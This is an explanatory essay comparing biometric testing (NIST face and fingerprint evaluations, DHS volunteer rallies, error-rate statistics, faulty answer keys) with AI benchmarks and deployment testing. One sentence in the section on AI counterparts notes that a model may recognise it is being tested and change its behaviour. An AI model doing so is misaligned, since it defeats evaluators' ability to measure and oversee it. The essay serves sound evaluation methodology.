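# From benchmark scores to deployment outcomes: the biometric model of technology, scenario and operational testing applied to AI safety

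## The three kinds of biometric test

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a large neural network that a company has trained to write, answer questions, program and operate other software. Developers, governments and outside researchers still judge the safety of these models largely by benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standard suite of curated data, specific tasks and success measures fixed in advance. The model answers the questions, and a program or a panel marks the answers to produce a score that can be compared with those of other models. This is called a model-level score because testers obtain it from the model alone, outside any product.

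Users encounter the model as part of a deployed pipeline, which is everything between input and consequence: the model with its instructions, tools, filters and settings, the people who use it, and any human reviewers who check its output. The outcome is what happens to people or work as a result, such as a correct diagnosis or accepted code. Readers of a benchmark often treat the model-level score as a forecast of outcomes. This is partly understandable, because nobody can test a system on every possible input, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* holds that benchmarks are valuable because they serve as proxies for real-world performance.

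Benchmark scores are a weak proxy for how a model behaves in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards, and cites error-prone models that scored close to more reliable ones on benchmarks. The gap exists partly because scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the computing power spent on each answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that products often run with different settings. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that an average can hide failures among particular groups, such as novice users.

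Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, had the same problem a generation earlier. Vendors quoted impressive error rates, but buyers had little idea what those rates meant for their own buildings. In February 2000 four researchers at NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, published a guide for these buyers, *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000), which sorted performance tests into technology, scenario and operational evaluations. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, adopted these categories, crediting the guide, and worked out the procedures and statistics for each. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then built their 19795 series around them. The current Part 1, *Biometric performance testing and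 reporting* (2021), sets out the principles, Part 2 (2007) covers technology and scenario tests, and Part 6 (2012) covers operational tests. By April 2026 ISO/IEC had marked Parts 1 and 6 for revision.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Suppose a firm is considering a face recognition lock for its office door. Each employee first enrols. A camera takes a picture, and the software stores a template of the face. Later the employee taps a badge, the lock takes a new picture, and a matching algorithm computes how similar it is to the template for that badge. The door opens if the similarity is high enough.

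A technology test examines the matching algorithm by itself. Testers run every entrant's algorithm on the same previously recorded pictures. They know who is in each picture, apart from labelling mistakes, so they know the right answer to every comparison. Because the pictures do not change, testers can repeat the test later or run it on a new algorithm. Recorded data also provides many more comparisons from the same number of people. A thousand strangers who each try a door once make a thousand attempts, whereas a thousand recorded faces, each compared with all the others, give 999,000 comparisons. ISO/IEC, in Part 2, counts this among the main benefits of technology tests, since it lets testers measure very low error rates.

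The most important rule is that the test data must be new to the algorithm. Otherwise, as Phillips and colleagues put it, "you're only testing the ability to tune a system to a particular data set". In FERET, a series of face recognition tests in the 1990s, research groups developed their algorithms on one set of images and were then tested on a sequestered set of 3,816. ISO/IEC extends the rule to people by barring anyone whose biometric data helped to develop or tune a system from serving in its test crew. Without the rule, AI benchmark scores can be inflated too. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, three of the strongest models would score 64 points instead of 48 if they were graded on the cases they could see. The gap was at most 3.1 points on five tasks whose hidden cases resembled the visible ones, and larger where the hidden cases tested something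 new.

A clean technology test still gives no forecast for a particular door, because its designers choose how hard the data should be. If every entrant scores near 100% the test cannot separate them, and if all of them fail it cannot either. Mansfield and Wayman called this the "Three Bears" rule, after the porridge that was neither too hot nor too cold. An error rate measured on data chosen in this way is partly a fact about the data. The FERET results that Phillips and colleagues report show how large that part can be. With the algorithms set so that 2% of impostor attempts succeeded, the best performer in each category wrongly turned away:

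- 0.4% of genuine attempts when both pictures came from the same day and the same lighting;
- 9% when the lighting differed;
- 11% when the pictures came from different days;
- 43% when more than a year and a half separated them.

To tell which of these figures apply to it, the firm would need to know how much daylight reaches its entrance and how old its enrolment pictures will get.

A scenario test tries the complete lock, including its camera, on people in a setting that models a real application. A laboratory might build a mock entrance with office lighting, recruit and enrol volunteers, and call them back a month or two later. Mansfield and Wayman suggested that interval for faces because they counted a haircut as an injury that needs time to heal. The testers know who each volunteer is, so they know the right answer unless someone misbehaves unnoticed. Sources differ on whether the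 test is repeatable. Phillips and colleagues held that it is not, and that testers can only test again under similar conditions, while ISO/IEC calls it "quasi-repeatable" if the testers control the surroundings and the human factors.

Scenario tests add the effects that people and equipment have on each other. Volunteers stand too close, look away, or get better at using the lock by the third attempt. Mansfield and Wayman observed that a strict lock also encourages people to present themselves carefully, while a lax one allows sloppiness. The pictures that reach the algorithm therefore depend partly on how strict the lock is, an effect that no stored set of pictures can reproduce. The main weakness of scenario tests is that the volunteers may not represent the target population. They may include too few people with regular jobs or disabilities, and those who object most strongly to the technology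 are unlikely to take part. Mansfield and Wayman thought that matching the volunteers to the target population "will always be a major problem" because the influence of demographic factors was so poorly understood.

An operational test measures one specific system in its real setting with its real users, such as the lock on a firm's door as its staff use it. The testers cannot control conditions such as the weather or the morning queue, and they cannot repeat the test, because another building or season will differ in unrecorded ways. Worse, they usually lack ground truth, the correct answers for judging the system's decisions. If the lock refuses 50 of 1,000 attempts in a week, the testers cannot tell from the log how many of the 50 were employees. Under Part 6 of the ISO/IEC standard, operational testers therefore report a "system rejection rate", the share of all attempts in which the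 system did not recognise the person. This rate includes wrongly refused employees, rightly refused strangers and people who walked off halfway. Even an observer at the door may not be able to tell whether the match failed or the gate was faulty.

The opposite error, letting a stranger in, is harder to detect because the log records a successful entry and the stranger, unlike a locked-out employee, has no reason to complain. To count these errors, the firm would need a guard to check identities or a group of known people to try the door on purpose, which would bring some scenario testing into the live site. ISO/IEC acknowledges that live operation alone may not capture everything, such as the effect of sunlight on a sensor, and that technology and scenario testing can fill in the gaps.

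The three kinds of test work best as a sequence that gradually narrows the choice of systems. The National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010) reports that Walt Disney World, which already used finger geometry at its turnstiles, tested alternatives in laboratory, technology, scenario and operational stages. Few organisations have a comparable site for live trials, though, and in 2007 ISO/IEC noted that the large majority of biometric tests were technology or scenario tests, so biometric systems, like AI systems, were tested relatively little in live use.

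### Error rates and the threshold

If the employee moves or has the sun behind them, the lock may not get a usable picture, which is called a failure to acquire. If it does get one, the matching algorithm can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly classifies as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects.

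The threshold is the similarity score above which the system declares a match. Raising it reduces false matches, which let strangers in, but increases false non-matches, which lock employees out. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with voice recognition over the telephone. When callers used the same handset as before, settings that accepted 10%, 5% and 1% of impostors rejected 1%, 2% and 7% of genuine speakers, respectively. When callers used a different type of handset, the same three settings rejected 25%, 38% and 63% of genuine speakers.

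The right threshold depends on the application. A bank may prefer to let a few impostors use a cash machine rather than annoy its customers, while a secure laboratory will turn away some legitimate users to keep impostors out. A false match rate therefore means very little on its own. ISO/IEC asks for both error rates at the same threshold and deprecates single-figure summaries such as the equal error rate, which is the value at the threshold where the two rates are equal, whereas AI leaderboards consist mostly of single figures.

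The matching rates are still properties of the algorithm. To get from them to what an employee experiences, ISO/IEC gives a formula for a lock that allows one attempt:

false reject rate = failure-to-acquire rate + false non-match rate × (1 − failure-to-acquire rate)

Suppose the camera fails to get a usable picture in 5% of attempts and the algorithm has a false non-match rate of 2%. The lock then turns away 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 6.9%, of the employees who try it. That is more than three times the vendor's 2%, although the vendor's figure was correct. The vendor could lower the 2% by making the camera reject more poor pictures, but that would raise the failure-to-acquire rate. The standard requires testers to report that rate alongside the others, so the vendor can't hide the added failures.

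Failures to acquire a usable image can dominate in practice. Phillips and colleagues describe a small test of a fingerprint login with 40 accounts, one for each finger of four people. The four people tried every finger on every account, for a total of 1,600 attempts, of which 40 should have succeeded. Errors from poor images ranged from 0.5% to 37% and false rejections from zero to 44%, and the person with the most image failures also had the most false rejections. False alarms never exceeded 0.4%, so a buyer who looked only at that rate would have thought the product excellent.

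The same algorithm, with the same score, can also produce different error rates under different rules of use. If the firm's algorithm has a false match rate of 0.1%, a stranger with a stolen badge and one attempt gets in about once in a thousand tries. If the lock allows three attempts, as many do, the chance rises to nearly 0.3%, assuming the attempts are independent. They generally are not, because a face that is wrongly matched once is more likely to be wrongly matched again. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to measure error rates for whole transactions rather than calculate them from single comparisons. If the firm abolishes badges, the lock must compare each visitor with all 200 stored templates. Again assuming independence, the chance that at least one template matches a stranger is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. All these figures also assume that the stranger simply shows their own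 face, because the early guidance excluded vulnerability to deliberate attack.

### How many trials a claim needs

Establishing a low error rate takes many trials, and two rules of thumb indicate how many. The rule of 3 says that if N independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if 300 strangers try the door and none gets in, the firm can claim an error rate of 1% or less. To claim 0.1%, it would need 3,000 strangers to try without any getting in.

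The rule of 30 applies when errors do occur. Once testers have counted at least 30 errors, they can say with 90% confidence that the true rate differs from the one they measured by no more than 30%. Mansfield and Wayman give the example of 30 false non-matches in 3,000 genuine attempts. The observed rate is 1%, and the true rate lies between 0.7% and 1.3% with 90% confidence. The rule works because a count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, and a 90% interval extends about 1.6 times as far, which gives about 9, or 30% of 30. A margin of 50% requires only 11 errors, but a margin of 10% requires at least 260.

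Testers can use the rule to work out in advance how large a test must be. For target error rates of 1% for false non-matches and 0.1% for false matches, they would need 3,000 genuine attempts and 30,000 impostor attempts. ISO/IEC estimates that the test would need 60,000 people if every attempt had to be fully independent of the others.

Laboratories do not recruit 60,000 people to test a door lock. They test a smaller group repeatedly, and both rules then overstate the precision of the results. Ten attempts by each of 100 people give less information than one attempt by each of 1,000, because individuals differ. Specialists call the difficult ones "goats", whom the system often fails to recognise, "lambs", whose templates attract a disproportionate share of false matches, and "wolves", whose own samples are unusually good at matching other people's templates. A group of 100 may contain no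 wolves, so the number of people matters more than the number of attempts. Beyond a certain size, adding more people stops helping, because the bias from who volunteered and where the test took place outweighs the sampling error, as Mansfield and Wayman also warn.

The same warning applies to AI. Suppose a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a safety benchmark. At best, the rule of 3 puts its failure rate below 1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The bound also applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the 300. If real users phrase their requests differently or spread them over a long conversation, the bound doesn't cover those requests, however many questions the benchmark contains.

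### Proposed counterparts in AI

The obvious counterpart of the technology test is the benchmark, in which a model on its own answers stored questions and is scored against an answer key. The comparison is imperfect because many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a matching algorithm run on stored photographs does not do.

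Two kinds of AI test could serve as the scenario test. In a staged trial, recruited people use a complete assistant for a set task. In a simulated environment, an AI agent works on something like a copy of a company's network, often with no people involved. The simulated environment is less like the biometric scenario test, whose purpose was to test a system with live people. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes that testers record a scenario's sector, use case, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and metrics. It leaves open how similar two scenarios must be before testers can fairly compare their results, a problem that also arises with the mock entrances used in biometric testing.

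Some AI tests will fall between the three kinds. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) grades benchmarks from 0 to 2 on how realistically they treat workflow and oversight. An isolated conversation scores 0, a task with tools or several steps scores 1, and a benchmark scores 2 only if review, policy and limits of authority affect what counts as success. A benchmark that scores 1 can look like a scenario test but leave out most of the deployed pipeline.

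The AI counterpart of the operational test would be measurement in live use, using production traffic (the real requests that users send to a released system), incident records and, ideally, outcomes. Ground truth is likely to be as scarce as it is at the office door. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, suggests asking which claim any such measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions.

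The pairings in the table are a proposal. They are useful only if each kind of AI test turns out to catch and miss roughly the same kinds of problems as its biometric counterpart.

| Biometric test | Proposed AI counterpart | What testers examine | On whom | Repeatable? | Right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Benchmark | The model alone | Nobody live; stored questions | Yes, apart from variation between runs | Yes, apart from mistakes in the answer key |
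| Scenario | Staged trial or simulated environment | A complete product or agent | Recruited people or simulated users | Roughly, under controlled conditions | Mostly, since the testers set the task |
| Operational | Measurement in live use | One deployed pipeline | Its real users | No | Often not, without extra checks |

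## Recorded data: NIST's tests of face and fingerprint algorithms

Most of NIST's biometric programmes are technology tests, which run software on recorded images. The main one for faces is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), called the Face Recognition Vendor Test in older reports. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency changed the name when it moved image analysis into a separate programme. One FRTE track covers one-to-one verification, as with the office lock that reads a badge first. Another covers one-to-many identification, as with the lock that searches all its stored templates.

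### How NIST scores an algorithm

Developers anywhere can enter NIST's tests for free. They wrap their software in a programming interface that NIST specifies, run it through a validation package, encrypt it and send NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out this procedure for video software. The entries are compiled "black boxes", so *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports error rates for each one but does not explain how it works.

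NIST publishes results under the developer's name, so nobody can enter anonymously (*Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, 2021). In 2021 a developer could submit one algorithm every four months, which made it hard to tune software to the hidden images by trial and error. In October 2026 NIST began to require newcomers to the one-to-many track to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

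NIST withholds its test images from developers, so they can neither train nor test on them. Grother and colleagues used six sets of images: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam pictures, visa application photographs, pictures from immigration lanes and pictures from registered-traveller kiosks. They kept the images secret because developers very often never see the images on which a customer will use their software, and a fair test should reproduce that condition.

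For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that holds false positives to a fixed rate, then reports how many genuine matches the algorithm misses at that threshold. This prevents developers from advertising a low miss rate that they got from a lax threshold. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* gives the limit for one-to-many searches as 0.3%, which means that no more than three in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database may return anybody. In the one-to-one track, the default false match rate is one in a million, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

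The choice of limit has a large effect. In 2021 the best algorithms put the right person at the top of the list in about 99.9% of searches among 12 million mugshots. But when false positives were limited to one search in 1,000, the two best missed the right person in 3% to 5% of searches, and the other leading algorithms in more than 8%. In thousands of cases the correct picture came first but its similarity score fell below the threshold. An automatic gate would miss those people, but a detective who reviews every list of candidates would still find them.

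### Results in 2026

A good face algorithm now misses very few people in clear photographs. Neurotechnology, a developer, reports a miss rate of 0.65% among 12 million mugshots on its own results page, *FRVT 1:N Identification*. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the same track. *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (ID Tech Wire, 2026) adds that the company reported first place in every mugshot identification test and over 40% fewer errors on visa pictures than its 2025 entry. A month later, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026), a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, stormed the leaderboard.

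More than 350 algorithms have entered the one-to-one track. In March, Biometric Update listed QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. Even the Iris ID algorithm that ranked 112th on one set of border pictures missed 1.08% of genuine matches at the one-in-a-million setting.

NIST tests fingerprint software in a similar way. NIST's *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)* (2024) states plainly that the test exercises the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself". In June 2026 the agency published a report card for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, as part of NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026). The algorithm searched 3 million people's prints, with false positives held to 0.1%:

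| Prints used for the search | Miss rate | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four fingers of the left hand | 0.30% | 747 |
| Four fingers of the right hand | 0.17% | 769 |
| Four fingers of both hands | 0.04% | 608 |
| All ten fingers | 0.01% | 435 |

With the same software and database, the miss rate varies thirtyfold depending on which fingers are used. Most of this variation is unsurprising because ten fingers carry more information than four, but the miss rate for the left hand was also nearly twice that for the right. The thresholds differ too, so an agency that set its threshold using one kind of print and then switched to another would no longer get the false positive rate it had chosen.

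These figures rest on few errors. About 10,000 of the searches in each row had a true match, so 0.30% means about 30 misses and 0.01% means one. Only the top row meets the rule of 30. In March the German company Dermalog reported no misses with ten fingers (Biometric Update, *0% false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation*). By the rule of 3, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.03%, so it does not show that Dermalog's software is better than NEC's.

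Face recognition is even more sensitive to the type of picture. In 2021 the more accurate algorithms missed close to 0.1% of people in mugshots but often more than 20% in the kiosk pictures, where many people were looking down or had part of their face outside the frame. Rankings also vary with the set of pictures. In January 2026 one algorithm came 131st, 146th, 178th and 181st on different sets, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

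### What large recorded tests do well

NIST runs every algorithm on the same pictures, so it can track progress and rank algorithms without worrying that one had easier volunteers. The Entrust algorithm placed 178th, where its predecessor had placed 289th. By 2018, at least 30 developers had overtaken the most accurate algorithm of late 2013, and Grother and colleagues report that the developers credited deep neural networks. Grother and colleagues also used recorded pictures to study ageing, which would be hard to do with volunteers in a laboratory. They enrolled the earliest picture of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. The most accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones did after four.

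The size of a test matters most for measuring differences between demographic groups. At a false match rate of one in a million, the rule of 30 requires 30 million comparisons between different people. A trial with 500 volunteers yields at most 249,500, with every face compared with every other. Even if the true rate for one group were ten times higher and all 500 volunteers belonged to it, the testers would expect only two or three false matches. NIST's 2019 demographic study used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people and found wide differences in accuracy between groups in most of the nearly 200 algorithms it tested. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that such disparities remained.

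### Why a score belongs to its database

The most thorough criticism of how people read these results came partly from within NIST. In *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* (2010), James Wayman, Antonio Possolo and Anthony Mansfield asked what a biometric test measures. Possolo headed NIST's statistical engineering division, and Wayman and Mansfield had written the 2002 guide to best practice.

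The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis in isolation. If a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. A biometric test likewise measures everything that goes into it, which in a technology test includes the software, the database and the answer key. The algorithm itself consists of several programs. One finds the print in the image, another extracts its features and a third compares them. A poor score doesn't show which of them failed.

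The second step came from Churchill Eisenhart, who founded NIST's statistical laboratory in 1947. He held that a measurement process doesn't measure anything until it is under statistical control, which means that the testers know what influences the result, and control and report those influences. Any influence they cannot control or report makes the result less certain, even if nobody has made a mistake.

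A technology test gives the same answer every time the same program is run on the same database, but Wayman and colleagues argued that this repeatability lasts only while nothing changes. They cited a table of NIST results for four fingerprint packages on four government databases, with the false match rate fixed at one in 10,000. Package D did better on the DHS2 database than on the DOS database, while Package F did worse. Knowing how the change of database affected Package D would not have let anyone predict even whether Package F would do better or worse.

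They concluded that a result holds only for the database that produced it. Package D accepted between 98.45% and 99.55% of genuine pairs, depending on the database, with an average of 99.12%. They thought it would be "highly misleading and scientifically wrong" to call this average the accuracy of Package D, because the four databases are not a random sample of all databases. They would report only the range across the databases tested, with a warning about mistakes in the answer key.

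Statistical margins of error assume a random sample from a larger population, but testers usually take the images they can get and often remove blank or poor ones. Wayman and colleagues therefore called the question of whether two packages differ significantly "given the size of the test" ill-posed. Their position is stricter than the rules of 3 and 30. Those rules show how few errors separate NEC and Dermalog, but even a million more searches of the same kind would not establish which product would do better on another agency's prints.

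The rankings are still useful despite this argument. A package that leads on mugshots, border pictures and webcam pictures is more likely to work well with a new camera than one that trails on all three. Wayman and colleagues accept such expert judgement, provided that nobody presents it as a calculation. NIST was similarly careful when US law required it to certify technology for checking visa applicants. It certified the systems' accuracy on the test data but declined to certify that any of them met the needs of a particular government application. An AI developer that quotes a benchmark score as evidence that a product is safe is making the kind of claim that NIST declined to make.

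Wayman and colleagues were no more optimistic about predictions from scenario and operational tests. Scenario tests partly measure how volunteers behave. Sandia National Laboratories tested a hand-geometry reader in 1991 and found an equal error rate of 0.2%, then tested a nearly identical device in 1993 and found 5% at the same threshold. An inquiry traced the increase to one participant who had been privately experimenting with hand placement. In operational tests, people who try to fool the system make more effort than volunteers posing as impostors, and the system may be right to reject an employee whose face is covered. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" therefore describe different quantities in scenario and operational tests. Wayman and colleagues concluded that the three kinds of test measure things that cannot be compared directly, and that widely varying results for one technology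 should surprise nobody.

### Errors in the answer key

Even on its own database, a technology test can only be as accurate as the identity labels used to score it. NIST once estimated that government databases contained about one labelling error per 1,000 records, so it cut off its graphs at an error rate of 0.1%. Wayman and colleagues calculated how such errors would affect the measured performance of a perfect matcher.

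Suppose a database really contains m pairs of prints from the same finger. The key wrongly marks j further pairs as matching and leaves out k of the true ones, so it lists m + j − k pairs in all. A perfect matcher rejects the j false pairs, and the key counts each of those correct decisions as an error:

apparent false non-match rate = j / (m + j − k)

With m = 10,000, j = 10 and k = 0, this is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, for a matcher that made no mistakes. The k omitted pairs appear as false matches, but they matter much less because there are far more pairs of different fingers. If the 10,000 pairs come from 20,000 prints, ten omissions add about one false match per 20 million comparisons.

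A bias of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters for a system that misses 5% of genuine pairs, but it triples the measured miss rate of a system whose true rate is 0.05%. Labelling errors also affect the best systems more because the errors are not random. If the key lists a pair of twins as one person, an accurate matcher that tells them apart is marked wrong, while a weaker one that confuses them is marked right. In the example above, suppose a second matcher accepts all ten false pairs and rejects five genuine ones. Its measured miss rate is 5/10,010, or 0.05%, so it ranks above the perfect matcher.

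Something similar happened in NIST's face tests in 2020, when the agency removed pictures that didn't belong in its frontal mugshot sets, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. The miss rate of every algorithm fell. The fingerprint answer key now seems to have far fewer than one error in 1,000. NEC's software missed only one match in about 10,000 searches, so the key can contain at most one wrongly marked match, unless the software also matched other prints that the key wrongly marked as matching.

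AI benchmarks have the same problem at a larger scale. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less, and marked their numerical answers against solutions from the physicists who contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The testers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found that Astra was correct in each of these cases and the contributor's solution contained a subtle error. Each faulty solution would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points without affecting the score of an agent that could not do the problem anyway.

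Faulty answer keys and marking can also distort comparisons between models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were due to faults in the question, the key or the marking. One automatic marker gave no credit for a correct formula because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form. On that benchmark, removing the faulty questions moved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from last of three models, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%. This reversal calls for some caution because the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Removing faulty ones could only help that model, while another might have lost marks it had earned under the old key.

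Checking only the answers marked wrong also misses any wrong answer that matches a faulty key. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are hard to guess, but it could easily happen on a multiple-choice test. NIST confirms suspected mistakes in its keys by methods independent of the recognition software.

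## Staged use: the US Homeland Security tests with volunteers

NIST's face tests use existing pictures, but a system at an airport checkpoint must first photograph travellers as they walk past. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests this step with volunteers in its Biometric Technology Rallies, which began in 2018 at the Maryland Test Facility near Washington. According to HSToday, better algorithms had reduced matching failures by then, but many systems still failed to get a picture quickly. A NIST chart in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (Vemury, 2022) shows that one American developer's algorithms missed 28% of genuine matches in 2017 and 0.4% in 2022.

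### The mock checkpoint

The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), the unit of the contractor SAIC that staffs the facility, told Maryland legislators that it recruits local people by race, gender and age, obtains their consent in private interviews and gives each a number, so the testers know who is in front of the camera. The volunteers then walk past an unstaffed camera, and matching algorithms compare the new pictures with ones on file. In the first rally, 364 volunteers completed 4,368 trials, or 12 each, according to Biometric Update's *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*.

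The main score is the share of volunteers whom the whole system identifies correctly, and DHS's minimum is 95%. The system fails to identify a volunteer if the camera misses them or the algorithm does not match them. DHS tests many cameras with many algorithms, which helps locate faults. A camera that does badly with every algorithm is probably at fault. Results can depend heavily on the pairing. In 2019 only 12 of 97 combinations met the goals, as Defense Daily reported, yet four algorithms identified everyone when paired with the same capture device.

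In 2020, DHS tested facial recognition on 582 volunteers with and without face masks. Inavate's *Homeland Security test sees 96% facial recognition success* gives the results for 60 combinations of six capture systems and ten algorithms. Without masks, the median combination identified 93% of people and the best identified all of them. With masks, the median fell 16 percentage points to 77% and the best fell four points to 96%, so a buyer could infer little about a typical product from the headline figure. The perfect score without masks is also less certain than it seems. Even if all 582 volunteers used that system, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5% by the rule of 3, and picking the best of 60 combinations makes a lucky result more likely.

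The mask round also shows how quickly recorded data can go out of date. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory pointed out that once masks became compulsory, the photos used in typical technology tests no longer resembled the faces at airports. In its own tests, staff could ask volunteers to put masks on.

### Identity checks by phone

DHS has since turned to remote identity checks, in which someone uses a phone to photograph an identity card and then their own face. The software checks that the card is genuine, that the face matches the one on the card, and that a live person is in front of the camera. DHS tested these steps separately in 2023 and 2024, and again in a 2025 rally whose results appeared in early 2026.

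Only some of this was a scenario test in the strict sense. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that, for the matching step, 1,633 volunteers took selfies with three models of phone, and the testers later ran the vendors' software offline on the pictures. The vendors had to set their thresholds for a false match rate of one in 10,000, but few systems came close to that rate on a separate set of comparisons between different people. Of 14 systems, four wrongly matched random strangers at least three times as often as intended, and five did so less than a third as often as intended. The rate was about ten times higher when the strangers were of the same gender and race and similar in age.

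DHS used two methods in the liveness step, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. It tested "active" systems, which require the user to interact with the camera, on live volunteers. It tested "passive" systems, which need no interaction and mostly judge a single picture, on stored samples. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median passive system rejected no genuine users, while the median active system rejected 15%. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a volunteer's trouble using the app counts against an active system but cannot affect the results of a passive system tested on stored samples.

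The active systems also wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The overall rejection rate therefore depends on how many older people DHS recruited, and a pensions office should expect a higher rate because more of its users are older.

The latest results, published in March 2026, are better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that two of six active systems kept false rejections within the 5% limit, which means the median was above 5%. IDEMIA's system rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. The table shows what share of genuine users the median and best systems accepted in each round.

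| Test | Median system | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint without masks, 2020 | 93% | 100% |
| Checkpoint with masks, 2020 | 77% | 96% |
| Checkpoint with small groups, 2022 | Below 95% | 97.4% |
| Active liveness check by phone, 2023–24 | 85% | 94% |
| Active liveness check by phone, 2025 rally | Below 95% | At least 95.2% |

The liveness rows cover only one of the three steps, so they overstate how many people would get through a complete identity check.

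### Where the failures arise

Most errors at the checkpoint occur during image capture, before the matching algorithm runs. The 2021 rally tested 50 combinations of camera and matching algorithm with 601 volunteers. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that three quarters of errors arose during capture and the rest during matching. In 2022, 575 volunteers walked through in small groups. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that capture caused most of the errors in 36 of 40 combinations, and that the testers attributed 97% of all errors to the camera. Masks may explain part of the difference between the two years, because they were a focus of the 2021 rally and make matching harder even when the camera works.

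The camera also accounts for much of the difference between demographic groups. Without masks, 22 of the 60 combinations in the 2020 rally reached 95% for Black volunteers and 32 for white volunteers, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). In a 2018 study of 11 commercial systems, the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory traced such differences largely to how well each camera photographed different skin tones. A technology test could miss this problem entirely, because if a camera cannot find some people's faces, no pictures of those people enter the database.

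Identity cards were the weak point in the phone tests. Fourteen of the 16 matching systems had a failure rate below 1% when processing selfies, but only six did when processing cards. Card processing caused 55% of all errors in the 2023–24 matching test, while the median false non-match rate was only about 0.2%.

The formula for a lock that allows one attempt shows why the early steps matter so much. Suppose 100,000 travellers with pictures on file walk past a camera with a failure-to-acquire rate of 5%, and the algorithm has a false non-match rate of 0.5%. The camera gets no usable picture of 5,000 people. The algorithm then rejects 0.5% of the other 95,000, or 475 people, which brings the total to 5,475:

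total false rejection = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05) × 0.005 = 5.475%

If the developer halves the algorithm's error rate to 0.25%, the total falls only to about 5.24%. Halving the camera's failure rate instead cuts the total to 2.99%. Halving the algorithm's errors would have helped much more at the 2017 miss rate of 28%, cutting the total from 31.6% to 18.3%.

The formula assumes that each traveller gets one attempt, that every failure counts as a rejection and that no other step can fail. At a real checkpoint, an officer could check the passport of anyone the system failed to recognise, so few of the 5,475 would miss a flight. The formula also requires a false non-match rate measured on the pictures that this camera passes on. A rate from NIST's mugshots could be used only if the algorithm handled both kinds of picture equally well.

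That last condition often fails because, as with the office lock, the camera's settings affect the algorithm's errors. Suppose the developer sets the camera to pass on 3,000 blurred pictures that it used to discard, and the algorithm rejects 30% of them. The product improves, with total rejections falling from 5,475 to 3,375, even though the algorithm's false non-match rate rises from 0.5% to 1.4%.

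### Testing the parts or the whole

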